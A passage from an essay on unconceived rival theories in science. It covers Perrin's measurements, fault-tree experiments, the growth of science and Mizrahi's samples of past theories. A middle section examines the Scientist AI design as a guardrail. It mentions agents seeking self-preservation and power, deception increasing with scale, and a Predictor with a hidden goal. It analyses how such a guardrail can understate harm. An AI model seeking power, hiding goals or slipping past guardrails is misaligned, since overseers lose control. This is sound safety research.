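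The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. Only successful new predictions can raise its probability. This solves the problem of the fated coin, but it also removes much of what made open-mindedness attractive. In 1915, the rule would have given general relativity no credit for explaining the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers already knew about it. Most people would want to treat Einstein's formula differently from a hypothesis that just copies the data. A prior that penalises contrived hypotheses can do this, but someone then has to judge how contrived each hypothesis is.

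### Could Perrin test atoms against their negation?

A scientist wouldn't need to list unconceived alternatives if she could test a claim directly against its negation. Sherrilyn Roush argued in *Tracking Truth* (2005) that the French physicist Jean Perrin had in effect done this for atoms.

Around 1908 Perrin studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. He watched grains of gamboge, a tree resin, through a microscope and recorded how far they wandered. Einstein had worked out in 1905 how far a grain should drift if molecules of the liquid strike it at random. Along any one direction, the average squared distance is

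RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, t the time elapsed, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the radius of the grain and N the number of molecules in a mole, a chemist's standard quantity. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could solve for it, and he got about 7 × 10²³. Counting how the number of grains thinned out with height gave him about the same figure by a different route. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

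Roush did not claim that Perrin had confirmed everything physicists then believed about atoms. She took a modest atomic hypothesis, that matter contains separate particles too small to see, which move at random and independently of one another. The more modest a claim is, the more its negation rules out, and some claims about randomness have a negation we can test. Let x₁ and x₂ be a grain's movements in one direction during two successive intervals. Then

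average of (x₁ + x₂)² = average of x₁² + average of x₂² + 2 × average of x₁x₂

If the two movements are independent and no current carries the grain, the last term is zero, and the average squared distance doubles when the time doubles. If a current, a vibration or anything else tends to keep the grain moving the same way, the last term is positive. An experimenter can check this without listing every possible push, but she can rule out only connections large enough to measure, because a very slight one would give nearly the same results as none.

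Stanford replied in a 2009 paper on the atomic theory and the catch-all that the historical evidence for unconceived alternatives undermines Roush's strategy, which will seldom, if ever, let scientists set out and test a complete range of hypotheses about fundamental matters. The strategy seems weakest in the step from the grain's random motion to its cause. To conclude that molecules cause the motion, we have to judge that it would be improbable without them. That is a judgement about the catch-all's likelihood, and it is only as good as our grasp of what else could jostle a grain at random. Weismann's two possibilities for the contents of a germ cell also looked exhaustive until de Vries proposed another.

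Perrin's different measurements of N agree closely, but we still have to make this judgement. When people say, as they often do, that the agreement would be an incredible coincidence if there were no molecules, they are giving the catch-all a very low likelihood. They may well be right, since it is hard to imagine how all these methods could give the same value of N without molecules, but Stanford tells us not to rely on what we find hard to imagine.

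On balance, Roush is more convincing about random motion, but Stanford is more convincing about fundamental theories in general. The modest atomic hypothesis falls between these cases, and later history favours Roush's confidence in it, though it doesn't vindicate her method. Physicists have since replaced almost everything their predecessors believed about the inside of the atom but have kept the separate particles, which shows how limiting a claim can make it safer from unconceived rivals.

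### How people judge "all other problems"

If scientists cannot calculate the catch-all's share, they will have to estimate it by judgement. An experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) suggests that people do this badly. It used fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. The main branches are broad causes, and each divides into more specific ones. Engineers had used such trees to estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor accident, where leaving out a branch could matter a great deal.

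The experimenters chose a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) divided college students into three groups and showed each group a different tree of possible causes. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The second group's tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third group's left out the battery, fuel and other engine branches. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

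Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", which now included the removed causes. The figure only doubled, so about a fifth of the missing 39% went to "all other problems" and the rest went to the three causes still listed.

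The students did not fully account for the missing branches, even though the instructions had told them that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and the diagram gave them a catch-all to fill in. A second study produced the same result, and people in it who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

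Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Slovic and colleagues explain it by availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. They wrote that what the diagram left out was "effectively out of mind". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. The categories may be ambiguous, so someone who thinks of a missing cause files it under a listed branch instead of "other". Or people may find the diagram credible and assume that whoever drew it included the important causes. That assumption would be sensible in ordinary life, so the mistake would look less like a failure of imagination.

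Later experiments on probability judgement point to another mechanism. People seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, and then adjust too little for what they know. Going from seven categories to four raises an equal share from about 14% to 25%, an increase of three quarters, which is not far from the doubling in the car experiment. The bias is weaker in people who know the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis show it. If scientists behave the same way, the probability they leave for unconceived theories will depend partly on how many theories they happen to have listed.

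The car experiment is limited evidence because it compared groups of people and did not check their estimates against records of real breakdowns. It shows that at least some of the estimates were wrong, but not which ones. Theorists who have spent years on a problem may also think harder about what is missing than students filling in a questionnaire. But the missing branches included causes like a faulty ignition, which most drivers could have thought of with a little effort and mechanics deal with every week. People are unlikely to be better at allowing for causes that nobody has ever thought of.

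### Estimating the reserve from a track record

There is a way round both the unknown likelihood and the unreliable guess, at least in principle. The probability of theory A after the evidence is the product of two numbers:

P(A | E) = P(A | E, and the truth is on the list) × P(the truth is on the list | E)

Ordinary Bayesian calculation supplies the first number, which was 95% in the example. The second number is how often, in similar cases, the list has turned out to contain the truth. Someone with a good record of such cases could estimate it directly, without working out what the unlisted theories would have predicted. If lists like hers had contained the truth 70% of the time, she would give A a probability of 95% of 70%, or about 67%.

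Engineers sometimes have such records. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. This figure includes failures from causes that nobody on the project had considered, so an engineer who finds nothing wrong with a new dam still has reason to put the risk above zero. Slovic and colleagues complain that engineers typically don't calculate failure probabilities for new dams. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved every problem that came up during construction.

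Fundamental theories are much harder to count than dams. There are few of them, they differ greatly, and nobody can say which of the ones we still accept count as successes. Ruhmkorff's objection to Stanford's sample of discarded theories applies here too, so neither the realist's small reserve nor Stanford's large one can be calculated.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) shows what an attempt might look like in particle physics. Supersymmetry holds that every known type of particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, but it has found none. Roughly speaking, the searches have ruled out partners that interact through the strong nuclear force with masses up to about 3 trillion electronvolts, some 3,000 times the mass of a proton. Dawid and Wells start from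 a physicist's general optimism or pessimism about whether theory building succeeds. The physicist must apply it consistently, let the field's record of successful predictions influence her priors, and not give two theories very different priors without a reason.

They conclude that an optimist should have lost only a moderate amount of confidence because of the collider's results and should still find supersymmetry at fairly low energies quite credible. A strong pessimist's confidence hardly changes, and it was already significant before the collider started. These conclusions will surprise physicists who gave up on the theory. The method has the advantage of making people state their attitude to unconceived theories and apply it to every case. It can't tell them which attitude to have, though, and the past success of particle physics may be a poor guide to energies where nobody has yet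 tested anything. (Dawid has argued elsewhere that a long search that finds no rival is itself evidence for a theory, which would justify a smaller reserve.)

The physicist Daniele Oriti would rather see scientists build the missing theories than set aside probability for them. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) argues that an alternative must be at least partly worked out before it gives anyone a reason to be cautious about an accepted theory. He assumes that other theories are possible, but this doesn't trouble him much, because he knows from his own work on quantum gravity how hard it is to make a theory that works. He advises scientists to construct as many rivals to the leading theory as possible, even when it isn't in difficulty. A rival can suggest tests nobody would otherwise have thought of, and can turn a small discrepancy that everyone ignores into a central prediction.

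This is good advice for a research community, and it allows probability to move from the catch-all to new theories as scientists develop them. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the catch-all's share in the meantime. Oriti himself stresses how much psychological and social biases restrict the theories that scientists develop. If he is right, the rivals they have constructed are a biased sample of the serious ones, and the difficulty of constructing a theory is no sign that it is false.

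## The Scientist AI proposal: averaging over the explanations a system can generate

Scientists need a catch-all hypothesis because they can list only a handful of theories. A computer could generate many more, and one that weighed every possible theory would not need a catch-all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a system that approximates this ideal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) sets out the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) revises it and gives it a mathematical framework.

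### The case for a system that only explains

The leading AI companies are trying to build agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to specify an agent's goals precisely enough to rule out harm. They also argue that self-preservation and power are useful for achieving almost any goal, so a capable agent would have reason to seek both.

They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions available to a system). Scientist AI should have a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two. It only outputs probabilities, keeps no memory from one question to the next, and gets no feedback during training about the effects of its answers. LawZero is building the system, and its overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), compares this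 ideal to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree.

The designers hope the system could help scientists speed up research and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Overconfidence is dangerous in this role. Bengio and colleagues point out that when two explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training can produce a neural network that relies entirely on one of them. If only the other explanation implies that an action is harmful, the network may rate the action as safe. They propose keeping every plausible explanation and averaging the predictions.

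### Weighing theories by fit and length

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. A theory's weight depends on how well it explains the data and how briefly one can write it down. Bengio and colleagues give the rule in words. In symbols, for a theory T and data D, it is

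P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and L(T) is the length of T in bits, the ones and zeros of computer code. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that halves for every extra bit. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Each independent observation that the longer theory makes twice as probable as the rival does compensates for one bit, so ten such observations bring the two theories level.

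To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers according to their weights:

P(Y | X, D) = sum over all theories T of P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

where X describes the situation and Y is a possible outcome. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The average is 20%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 5% would block the action even though half the weight is on a theory that makes it harmless.

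No computer can go through every theory like this, so the designers want to train neural networks to approximate the result. They think this will need much less real-world data than current methods, because it is often easier to state how the world works than to deduce what follows. Their example is the board game Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, and AlphaGo became better than any human player by practising on games generated from the rules. A world model could likewise generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as computing power allowed.

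### What more computing power would achieve

Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power will reliably make Scientist AI more accurate. Its training objective has a single best solution, at which the network gives exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes, and more training should bring the network closer to that solution. (They exclude questions that assume something with zero probability, which have no well-defined answer.) They contrast this with current language models, citing experiments in which deceptive behaviour increased with scale. If they are right, more computing power would make Scientist AI both more capable and safer.

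Researchers say they have so far tried these methods only on theories that cover narrow subjects and are short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The claim also concerns only how closely the network approximates its target. The language, the prior and the data determine that target before training begins. So whether more computing power would help with a missing theory depends on why the theory is missing.

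### Three ways to miss a theory

A system may be unable to consider a theory because its language can't express it. Its hypothesis space consists of all the hypotheses it could express, and it can't assign any probability to a hypothesis outside that space. The human equivalent would be Mill's hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive." Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by putting no limit on the length of a theory. A language that includes mathematics and computer code could express almost every theory in the history of science. It could have expressed even general relativity in 1882, because Bernhard Riemann had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein later used.

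The prior may give the theory a very low probability. A theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. Evidence can make up the difference only if the two theories disagree about something that somebody has observed. If they agree about all the data so far and disagree only about an action nobody has tried, the longer theory stays a million times less probable, much as relativity would have stayed improbable in 1785 on Magnus's account. Bengio and colleagues rely on this penalty to argue that the system will not favour theories with hidden agendas, because an agenda takes extra bits to describe. But the penalty also applies to a true theory with an extra clause about a danger that nobody has encountered.

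Finally, the theory may deserve a high probability but never receive it because the proposal mechanism (the part of the system that generates candidate explanations) doesn't produce it. The language can express the theory, which is reasonably short and fits the data well. Most of Stanford's historical cases look like this. Biologists in 1868 had the words to describe a common-cause theory of heredity, and many might have found it plausible if somebody had suggested it. A system has good coverage if the explanations it generates include the ones that deserve substantial probability.

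The convergence claim covers only this last kind of failure, and only in the limit of unlimited computing power, where the system would eventually try every theory it could express. More computing power can't extend the language or change the prior.

Scientist AI can be compared with an ideal predictor that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. He treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gave a program of n bits a prior of 2⁻ⁿ. To predict what comes next in a stream of data, the predictor keeps all the programs whose output matches the data so far and averages their predictions, weighted by their priors. In theory, this works very well. If a program of K bits can describe the process that generates a stream of ones and zeros, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up, on average, to no more than about 0.35 × K, however long the stream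 runs. If K is 100, the limit is about 35. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor could make errors that large no more than about 140 times.

But nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce the next output. Scientist AI similarly favors short theories but can use only the ones it generates.

| Why a theory is missing | Does more computing power help? | Could it happen to Solomonoff's predictor? |
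|---|---|---|
| The language can't express it | No | Only if no program can express it |
| The prior gives it almost nothing | No, though more evidence may | Yes, until the evidence makes up for its length |
| The system never proposes it | Yes, but only in the limit is success certain | No |

The prior also depends on the choice of language, even in Solomonoff's ideal. Translating theories from one programming language to another changes their lengths by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the translating program. Enough evidence will outweigh any such change, but a translator of only 300 bits could change the relative priors of two theories by a factor of 10⁹⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

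### How training can succeed and still miss the best theory

Bengio and colleagues suggest generating the theories with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, as a writer builds a sentence from words, and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. A theory's score is its prior times its likelihood. Using scores is convenient because one can in principle calculate a theory's score without considering any other theory, whereas calculating its probability requires dividing that score by the sum of all theories' scores.

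One standard training method, trajectory balance, deals with this by learning the sum along the way. Suppose the network builds an object x in n steps, starting from nothing (s₀) and passing through partly built versions s₁, s₂ and so on until it reaches sₙ = x. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is

[ log ( Z × F(s₁ | s₀) × … × F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) ) − log ( R(x) × B(s₀ | s₁) × … × B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ) ) ]²

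Here R(x) is the object's score and Z is the network's current estimate of the sum of all the scores. Each F is the probability that the network takes a particular step forwards. Each B is the probability of a particular step backwards, which matters when the network can build the same object in more than one order. If there is only one way to build each object, every B is 1, and the Fs multiply to give P(x), the probability that the network produces x. The loss is then

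[ log ( Z × P(x) / R(x) ) ]²

This is zero when P(x) equals R(x) / Z. If it is zero for every possible object, the network produces them all in the right proportions and Z is the true sum.

In practice, the network calculates the loss only for the objects it visits during training. Suppose theories A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 7, and training never visits C. The network can bring the loss to zero on A and B by setting Z to 3 and giving C almost no probability.

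| | Score | Visited in training | Probability the system reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 2 | Yes | 67% | 20% |
| Theory B | 1 | Yes | 33% | 10% |
| Theory C | 7 | No | about 0% | 70% |

The system has made the same mistake as the physicist who divided her probability between particles and waves in an ether. It has the right ratio between A and B, but its Z is the sum over only the theories it has visited instead of all of them. This error can't be detected from the loss on A and B, which would also be zero if Z were 10 and the network had the correct probabilities.

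The error could be serious in a guardrail. Suppose A and B each give an action a 1% chance of causing harm and C gives it 90%. Averaging over A and B gives 1%, while the correct figure is 63%. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting confidence intervals around the system's estimates to allow for imperfect training. But an interval based on how much the known theories disagree would be very narrow here because A and B agree exactly.

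Experiments might not expose the mistake either. Bengio and colleagues want the system to suggest experiments that should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. It would estimate how informative each experiment would be by drawing theories from its own posterior and simulating the results. Since C would almost never come up in these simulations, the system would choose experiments that distinguish A from B. An unexpected result could still show that both are wrong, but only if C happened to make a different prediction from A and B in the same experiment.

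A single visit to C would make a great difference. If the network gives C a probability of one in a million, the loss on that visit is about 215, and further training on all three theories would move Z towards 10 and the probabilities towards their correct values. But a network that samples only from its current probabilities would need about a million attempts on average to produce C once, so designers make GFlowNets explore less promising objects too. Purely random exploration would not be enough for realistic theories, because guessing one particular string of 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years on average at a billion guesses a second.

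The network must therefore infer where good theories might be from the ones it has already scored. Bengio and colleagues compare this to someone who cannot see trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The height of the ground at each point stands for the probability of a theory. After climbing several mountains, the person may guess where others are, but Bengio and colleagues write that "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all without visiting every point.

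This kind of search works best when theories that resemble a good theory are also fairly good. The history of Mercury's orbit suggests that this isn't always so. Einstein's 1913 calculation explained less than half of the discrepancy, while Hall's adjusted exponent explained all of it. Scores based on Mercury alone would have given more reason to keep adjusting Newton's law than to keep working on curved spacetime. Einstein continued because he had other reasons to think the approach was promising, and a good proposal mechanism would also need some basis besides scores for pursuing a theory.

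### Seeding the system with human theories

Bengio and colleagues themselves make the comparison with science, where researchers may not know whether a better theory exists or where to look for it, and where considering every valid theory would take more computing power than anyone could have. They propose giving Scientist AI access to all existing human scientific theories, so that it can calculate the prior and likelihood of each. In the example, this would help if somebody had already published theory C. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the discovery of better theories, and claim only that the system would not overlook a theory that scientists had already proposed.

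This would improve on what individual scientists can do. A system that had scored every published theory of heredity might have given due weight to Galton's stirp theory, whose value Darwin missed. People in the fault-tree experiment underrated a faulty ignition when the diagram left it out, but a system that worked through every cause in the repair manuals would not.

But the seeds can't include an unconceived alternative, because nobody has proposed it. A system seeded in 1910 with every published explanation of Mercury's orbit would still have had to come up with curved spacetime by itself. Seeding brings a system's coverage up to that of the scientific community, which Stanford argues in his new induction has repeatedly been inadequate.

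Human theories may still help the system to find new ones. It could combine parts of two theories that no scientist had thought of combining, or notice a pattern in the theories that succeeded. As with Muntean's argument about unification, this seems more promising when the right concepts already exist than when a theory needs new concepts. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems actually propose good explanations that people have missed.

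Even a theory on the list may not get its proper weight. Bengio and colleagues explain that when a theory's predictions are hard to calculate, the system will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data. For a question about a large molecule, it may give more weight to an approximate theory from chemistry than to quantum physics, because nobody can solve the quantum equations for so many particles. That is sensible if the approximation works, but a system might also mark down a theory like the fractal universe that Hogg discusses for being hard to calculate, even if it were true.

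### The 2026 version: an Explainer and a Predictor

The central component of the 2026 design is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain the matter in question. These statements are latent, meaning that the data do not directly show whether they are true. The Predictor assigns a probability to each, so the Explainer does not determine how credible its own proposals are.

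The designers also want to change the training data by converting ordinary text into records of who said what. If a website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record shows only that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent statement, which Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include when it explains why somebody made the claim. They want the Predictor to learn about the world without imitating the people who write about it. As a side effect, claims people have made automatically become hypotheses, which is a form of seeding. The Explainer still has to generate any hypothesis that nobody has stated.

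To see how the two components work together, let x be the evidence, y the statement in question and z a latent statement that the Explainer has proposed. Writing Q for the Predictor's probabilities, the rules of probability require that

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

There are usually too many latent statements to go through every combination, so the system samples a few sets of them and averages the results.

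The food inspector's five *Salmonella* tests all came back positive. Let z be "a careless kitchen caused these results" and y be "the next test will be positive". If the system doesn't allow for contaminated test strips, it will be almost certain of z and give y a probability of about 20%, the infection rate in a careless kitchen. If it gives contamination a prior of 1%, as in the earlier calculation, it will give z a probability of only about 2% and y about 99%.

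The formula improves on a list of rival theories because "not z" is a catch-all that covers every other cause, including those the Explainer hasn't proposed. If the Predictor has learned from other data that test strips are sometimes contaminated, it may give "not z" enough probability even if the Explainer never proposes contamination. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. But to use the formula, it has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if z were false. Since it learns about unobserved causes largely by assigning probabilities to the Explainer's proposals during training, it may have learned little about a cause the Explainer has never proposed.

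Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and argue that only the estimator has to be trustworthy. They accept a generator that sometimes produces misleading arguments, because a neutral estimator can reject them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover offers a proof and a simple, reliable verifier checks it.

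This argument is convincing for bad explanations but much less so for missing ones. In a proof system, if the prover fails to produce a proof, the verifier does not accept the claim, which is usually the safe result. But if a generator fails to produce an explanation that implies an action is dangerous, the action looks safer than it is. The estimator can reject a bad explanation, but it can't make up for a missing one unless it has already learned about that danger in some other way. LawZero likens the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory, and Stanford thinks scientists have repeatedly failed at that task.

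### What the 2026 paper assumes and leaves open

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on assumptions to deal with the ways a system could miss a theory. They assume that the language can express at least one correct causal model, and they argue in support that a language including computer code of unlimited length could express every known scientific model. They also assume that the prior gives every causal model some probability, although a long model may get extremely little.

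They also assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's probabilities converge on the target posterior, meaning that the proportion of questions on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin falls towards zero. From this they prove that the Predictor will seldom be confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. For example, it will seldom put the probability of harm below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. The guardrail that reported 1% instead of 63% made an error of this kind. The proof depends on convergence, and it can't show that training will find the theories that convergence requires.

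"Rare" here means rare among the questions people actually put to the system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. They compare this to well-established theories that later experiments overturned by testing previously untested conditions. These remaining errors are a problem for a guardrail because a proposal to do something entirely new is an unusual question, and missing an explanation there could be especially harmful.

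Even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly might not detect a danger. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, so data from the first few years of its use might give a perfect Bayesian reasoner little evidence of the danger. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior adequately captures the relevant hazards, or whether a finite dataset contains enough information for it to do so.

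Their main safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor whose errors are coordinated in a way that causes harm, as they would be if it had a hidden goal. The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A mistake caused by an explanation the Explainer never proposed would be honest in their sense, but it might not be isolated, because one missing explanation can distort the answer to every question it bears on.

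## Have scientists become better at finding rival theories?

How much Scientist AI would gain from human theories depends on how good today's scientists are at finding rival theories. If scientists have improved since the 19th century, the failures over heredity and Mercury's orbit are a poor guide to their ability now.

### Most science is recent

Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, defends realism by pointing to how fast science has grown. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, and the number of scientists has grown about as fast. If work doubles every d years, the share of all work ever done that falls in the last T years is

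1 − 2^(−T/d)

With a doubling time of 20 years, this gives 88% for 1950 to 2010 and 96% for 1915 to 2010. Fahrbach is slightly more cautious, saying that scientists have done at least 80% of all their work since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915. Derek de Solla Price, who first measured this growth, expected it to level off, but Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) note that he was wrong.

Scientists gave up every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of the work they have done by now. Fahrbach concludes that the list is not a representative sample. He adds a calculation about light. Between 1600 and 1915 the accepted theory of light changed at least four times, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. He puts current output at over 6 million articles a year, so the same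 rate would give us a revolution every other month. (Other estimates from around that time are closer to 1.5 million, which would still mean about two revolutions a year.)

This calculation refutes only the idea that revolutions come at a fixed rate per article, which few people believed. Fahrbach's more interesting claim is that our most successful theories have hardly changed in the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the periodic table, the germ theory of disease and the existence of billions of galaxies. The more widely a theory applies, the more chances it has to fail. Every chemical reaction is a small test of the periodic table, because an element might appear or vanish when it shouldn't. Theories like these have passed far more tests than the phlogiston theory did.

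Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics off his list because he thinks it needs separate treatment. Stanford could probably accept several of the entries, such as the claim that sound consists of waves in air. Fahrbach's own paper also mentions an exception, plate tectonics, which had an arguably successful predecessor. Most geologists changed their minds about whether continents move in the 1960s, well inside his period of stability. Fahrbach can tolerate one or two exceptions, and this one isn't a clear case of a missed rival, because Alfred Wegener had proposed continental drift in 1912 and most geologists had rejected it.

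Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, accuses Fahrbach and Devitt of tacitly claiming a privileged position for the present. Earlier generations could have used the same argument to defend their own theories, and we know they would have been wrong. Exponential growth supports his point, because it makes most scientific work recent in every generation. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 99.9% of all the work scientists had done by 1900 came after Newton published his mechanics in 1687, and the theory had survived all of it. Fahrbach estimates that 99% of all biologists have worked since evolution became the dominant theory, so by this measure Newton's mechanics was at least as secure in 1900 as evolution is now.

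Fahrbach's best answer is that the absolute number of tests matters more than the proportion. A theory that has survived tens of millions of articles has passed many more tests than Newton's had in 1900. *Theory Change and Degrees of Success* accordingly treats success as a matter of degree. This increase in testing is real, and it should make us more confident in theories that scientists use every day. But it helps only if the tests are varied enough. Newton's mechanics would still have looked sound after any number of further tests on slow objects in weak gravity.

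Even a perfect record would support only part of what a realist believes. Fahrbach himself divides the inference from success to truth into three steps:

P(true | successful so far) = P(true | fits all possible observations) × P(fits all possible observations | never fails a test) × P(never fails a test | successful so far)

The growth of science supports a high value for the last factor. If a missed rival agreed with the accepted theory in every test anyone ever carried out, that factor would stay at 1 and one of the others would be lower. Fahrbach gives the example of two theories that only a galaxy-sized collider could tell apart, though he thinks such cases are rare. Stanford mainly disputes the last factor. Fahrbach reads him as expecting our theories to keep making successful predictions of familiar kinds but to fail when they predict something new.

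### A test based on agreement

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a different way to pick out the safe parts of science. In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he calls a claim future-proof if it will last as long as science does. A claim meets his standard if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact and they form a large, international and diverse community. Vickers advises outsiders to look at the level of agreement instead of weighing the evidence themselves. He says no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

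Diversity should help scientists find rival theories, because people with different training are more likely to think of different explanations. But scientists may also agree because none of them has thought of an alternative. Nearly every physicist in 1880 would have called Newton's law of gravity a fact. Vickers could fairly answer that physicists were then a small and mostly European group. However, few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the mid-20th century, so the clean record he relies on covers only a few generations and is shorter than the one Newton's mechanics had. Vickers also thinks that fundamental physics is especially vulnerable to underdetermination, so his standard is least reassuring in the field where Newton's theory failed.

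### Random samples of past theories

Mizrahi criticises Laudan's list as hand-picked. In 2013 he instead drew random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws, and found that scientists still accept many more of them than they reject. Wray called this preliminary work and thought the samples too small to settle the question yet. Mizrahi responded with more samples in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*.

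For the main one, he searched Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He picked 40 of the 1,046 entries at random and sorted them by whether scientists still believe in the thing described.

| Status today | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | atom, photon, enzyme, covalent bonds |
| Abandoned | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
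| Debated | 5 | superstrings, multiverse, jumping genes |

Three of the 40 sampled entries were abandoned ideas, so the true share among all 1,046 is probably between 2% and 20%. That is enough to show that abandoned ideas are a minority of the entries, but the bigger worry is that the entries may not represent past science fairly. Editors write dictionaries of physics and chemistry mainly for people who want to understand current science, so they have little reason to include every failed idea, although Mizrahi points out that they do include some. Many of the 40 entries, such as "oxidation" and "excitation energy", are hardly theories. Some of the sorting is also odd. Biologists no longer debate whether jumping genes exist, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them.

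Mizrahi also searched life-science articles published since 1982 for the word "posit" or a variant of it, and took 50 of the results at random. These mentioned 32 things scientists currently believe in, and a similar search in physics produced 42. He compares these totals with the 12 theories on Laudan's list and the 20 on a later list by Vickers. The comparison has little value, because recent articles naturally discuss things scientists now believe in, and the length of each list depends on how many examples its author collected.

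Mizrahi's evidence about how long ideas last is better. Chemists believed in phlogiston for less than 80 years, while oxygen and molecules have lasted for more than two centuries. Mizrahi argues that if science were a graveyard of theories, nothing would have lasted that long. But physicists also believed in Newton's absolute space for more than two centuries, and it is one of the three abandoned entries in his own sample. A word can also outlive the theory behind it. Wray's example is "planet", which meant a wandering star to Ptolemy's followers and a body orbiting the Sun to Copernicus. Mizrahi replies that scientists may keep referring to the same things while their descriptions change, but Stanford calls this kind of success Pyrrhic.

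The main problem with using these samples to test Stanford's argument is that they don't measure how often scientists missed rival theories. Photons, quarks and isotopes all count as accepted in Mizrahi's table, but there was a time when nobody had thought of any of them. Physicists in 1880 explained light without photons and had missed the theory that photons belong to, yet the photon counts as a success for realism in the table. Even if every idea in a sample is now accepted, scientists could have missed each one for decades.

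The samples help address Ruhmkorff's objection that Stanford looked only at theories scientists later discarded. They suggest that many other ideas have survived, although counts based on dictionaries are probably too high.

### Has science become more conservative?

Godfrey-Smith argued that a large community in which information flows freely may find rivals that no individual scientist would. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, agrees that today's communities are bigger, better connected and better funded. But he points out that realists need scientists to have improved so much that they can now find nearly all the serious alternatives. He argues that scientists have instead got worse at this, because the most important changes in how science works have discouraged radical ideas.

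The earliest of these changes was the rise of the professional scientist in the mid-19th century. Before then, people with private money, a patron or another occupation did most research. Darwin, who had private money, and Mendel, who was a monk, could pursue an eccentric idea for years without risking their income. A professional depends on colleagues who judge whether the work is interesting and promising, and those colleagues tend to share assumptions about what makes a theory sensible. Patrons sometimes interfered too, but few of them knew enough to object to a theory, and they didn't all object to the same things.

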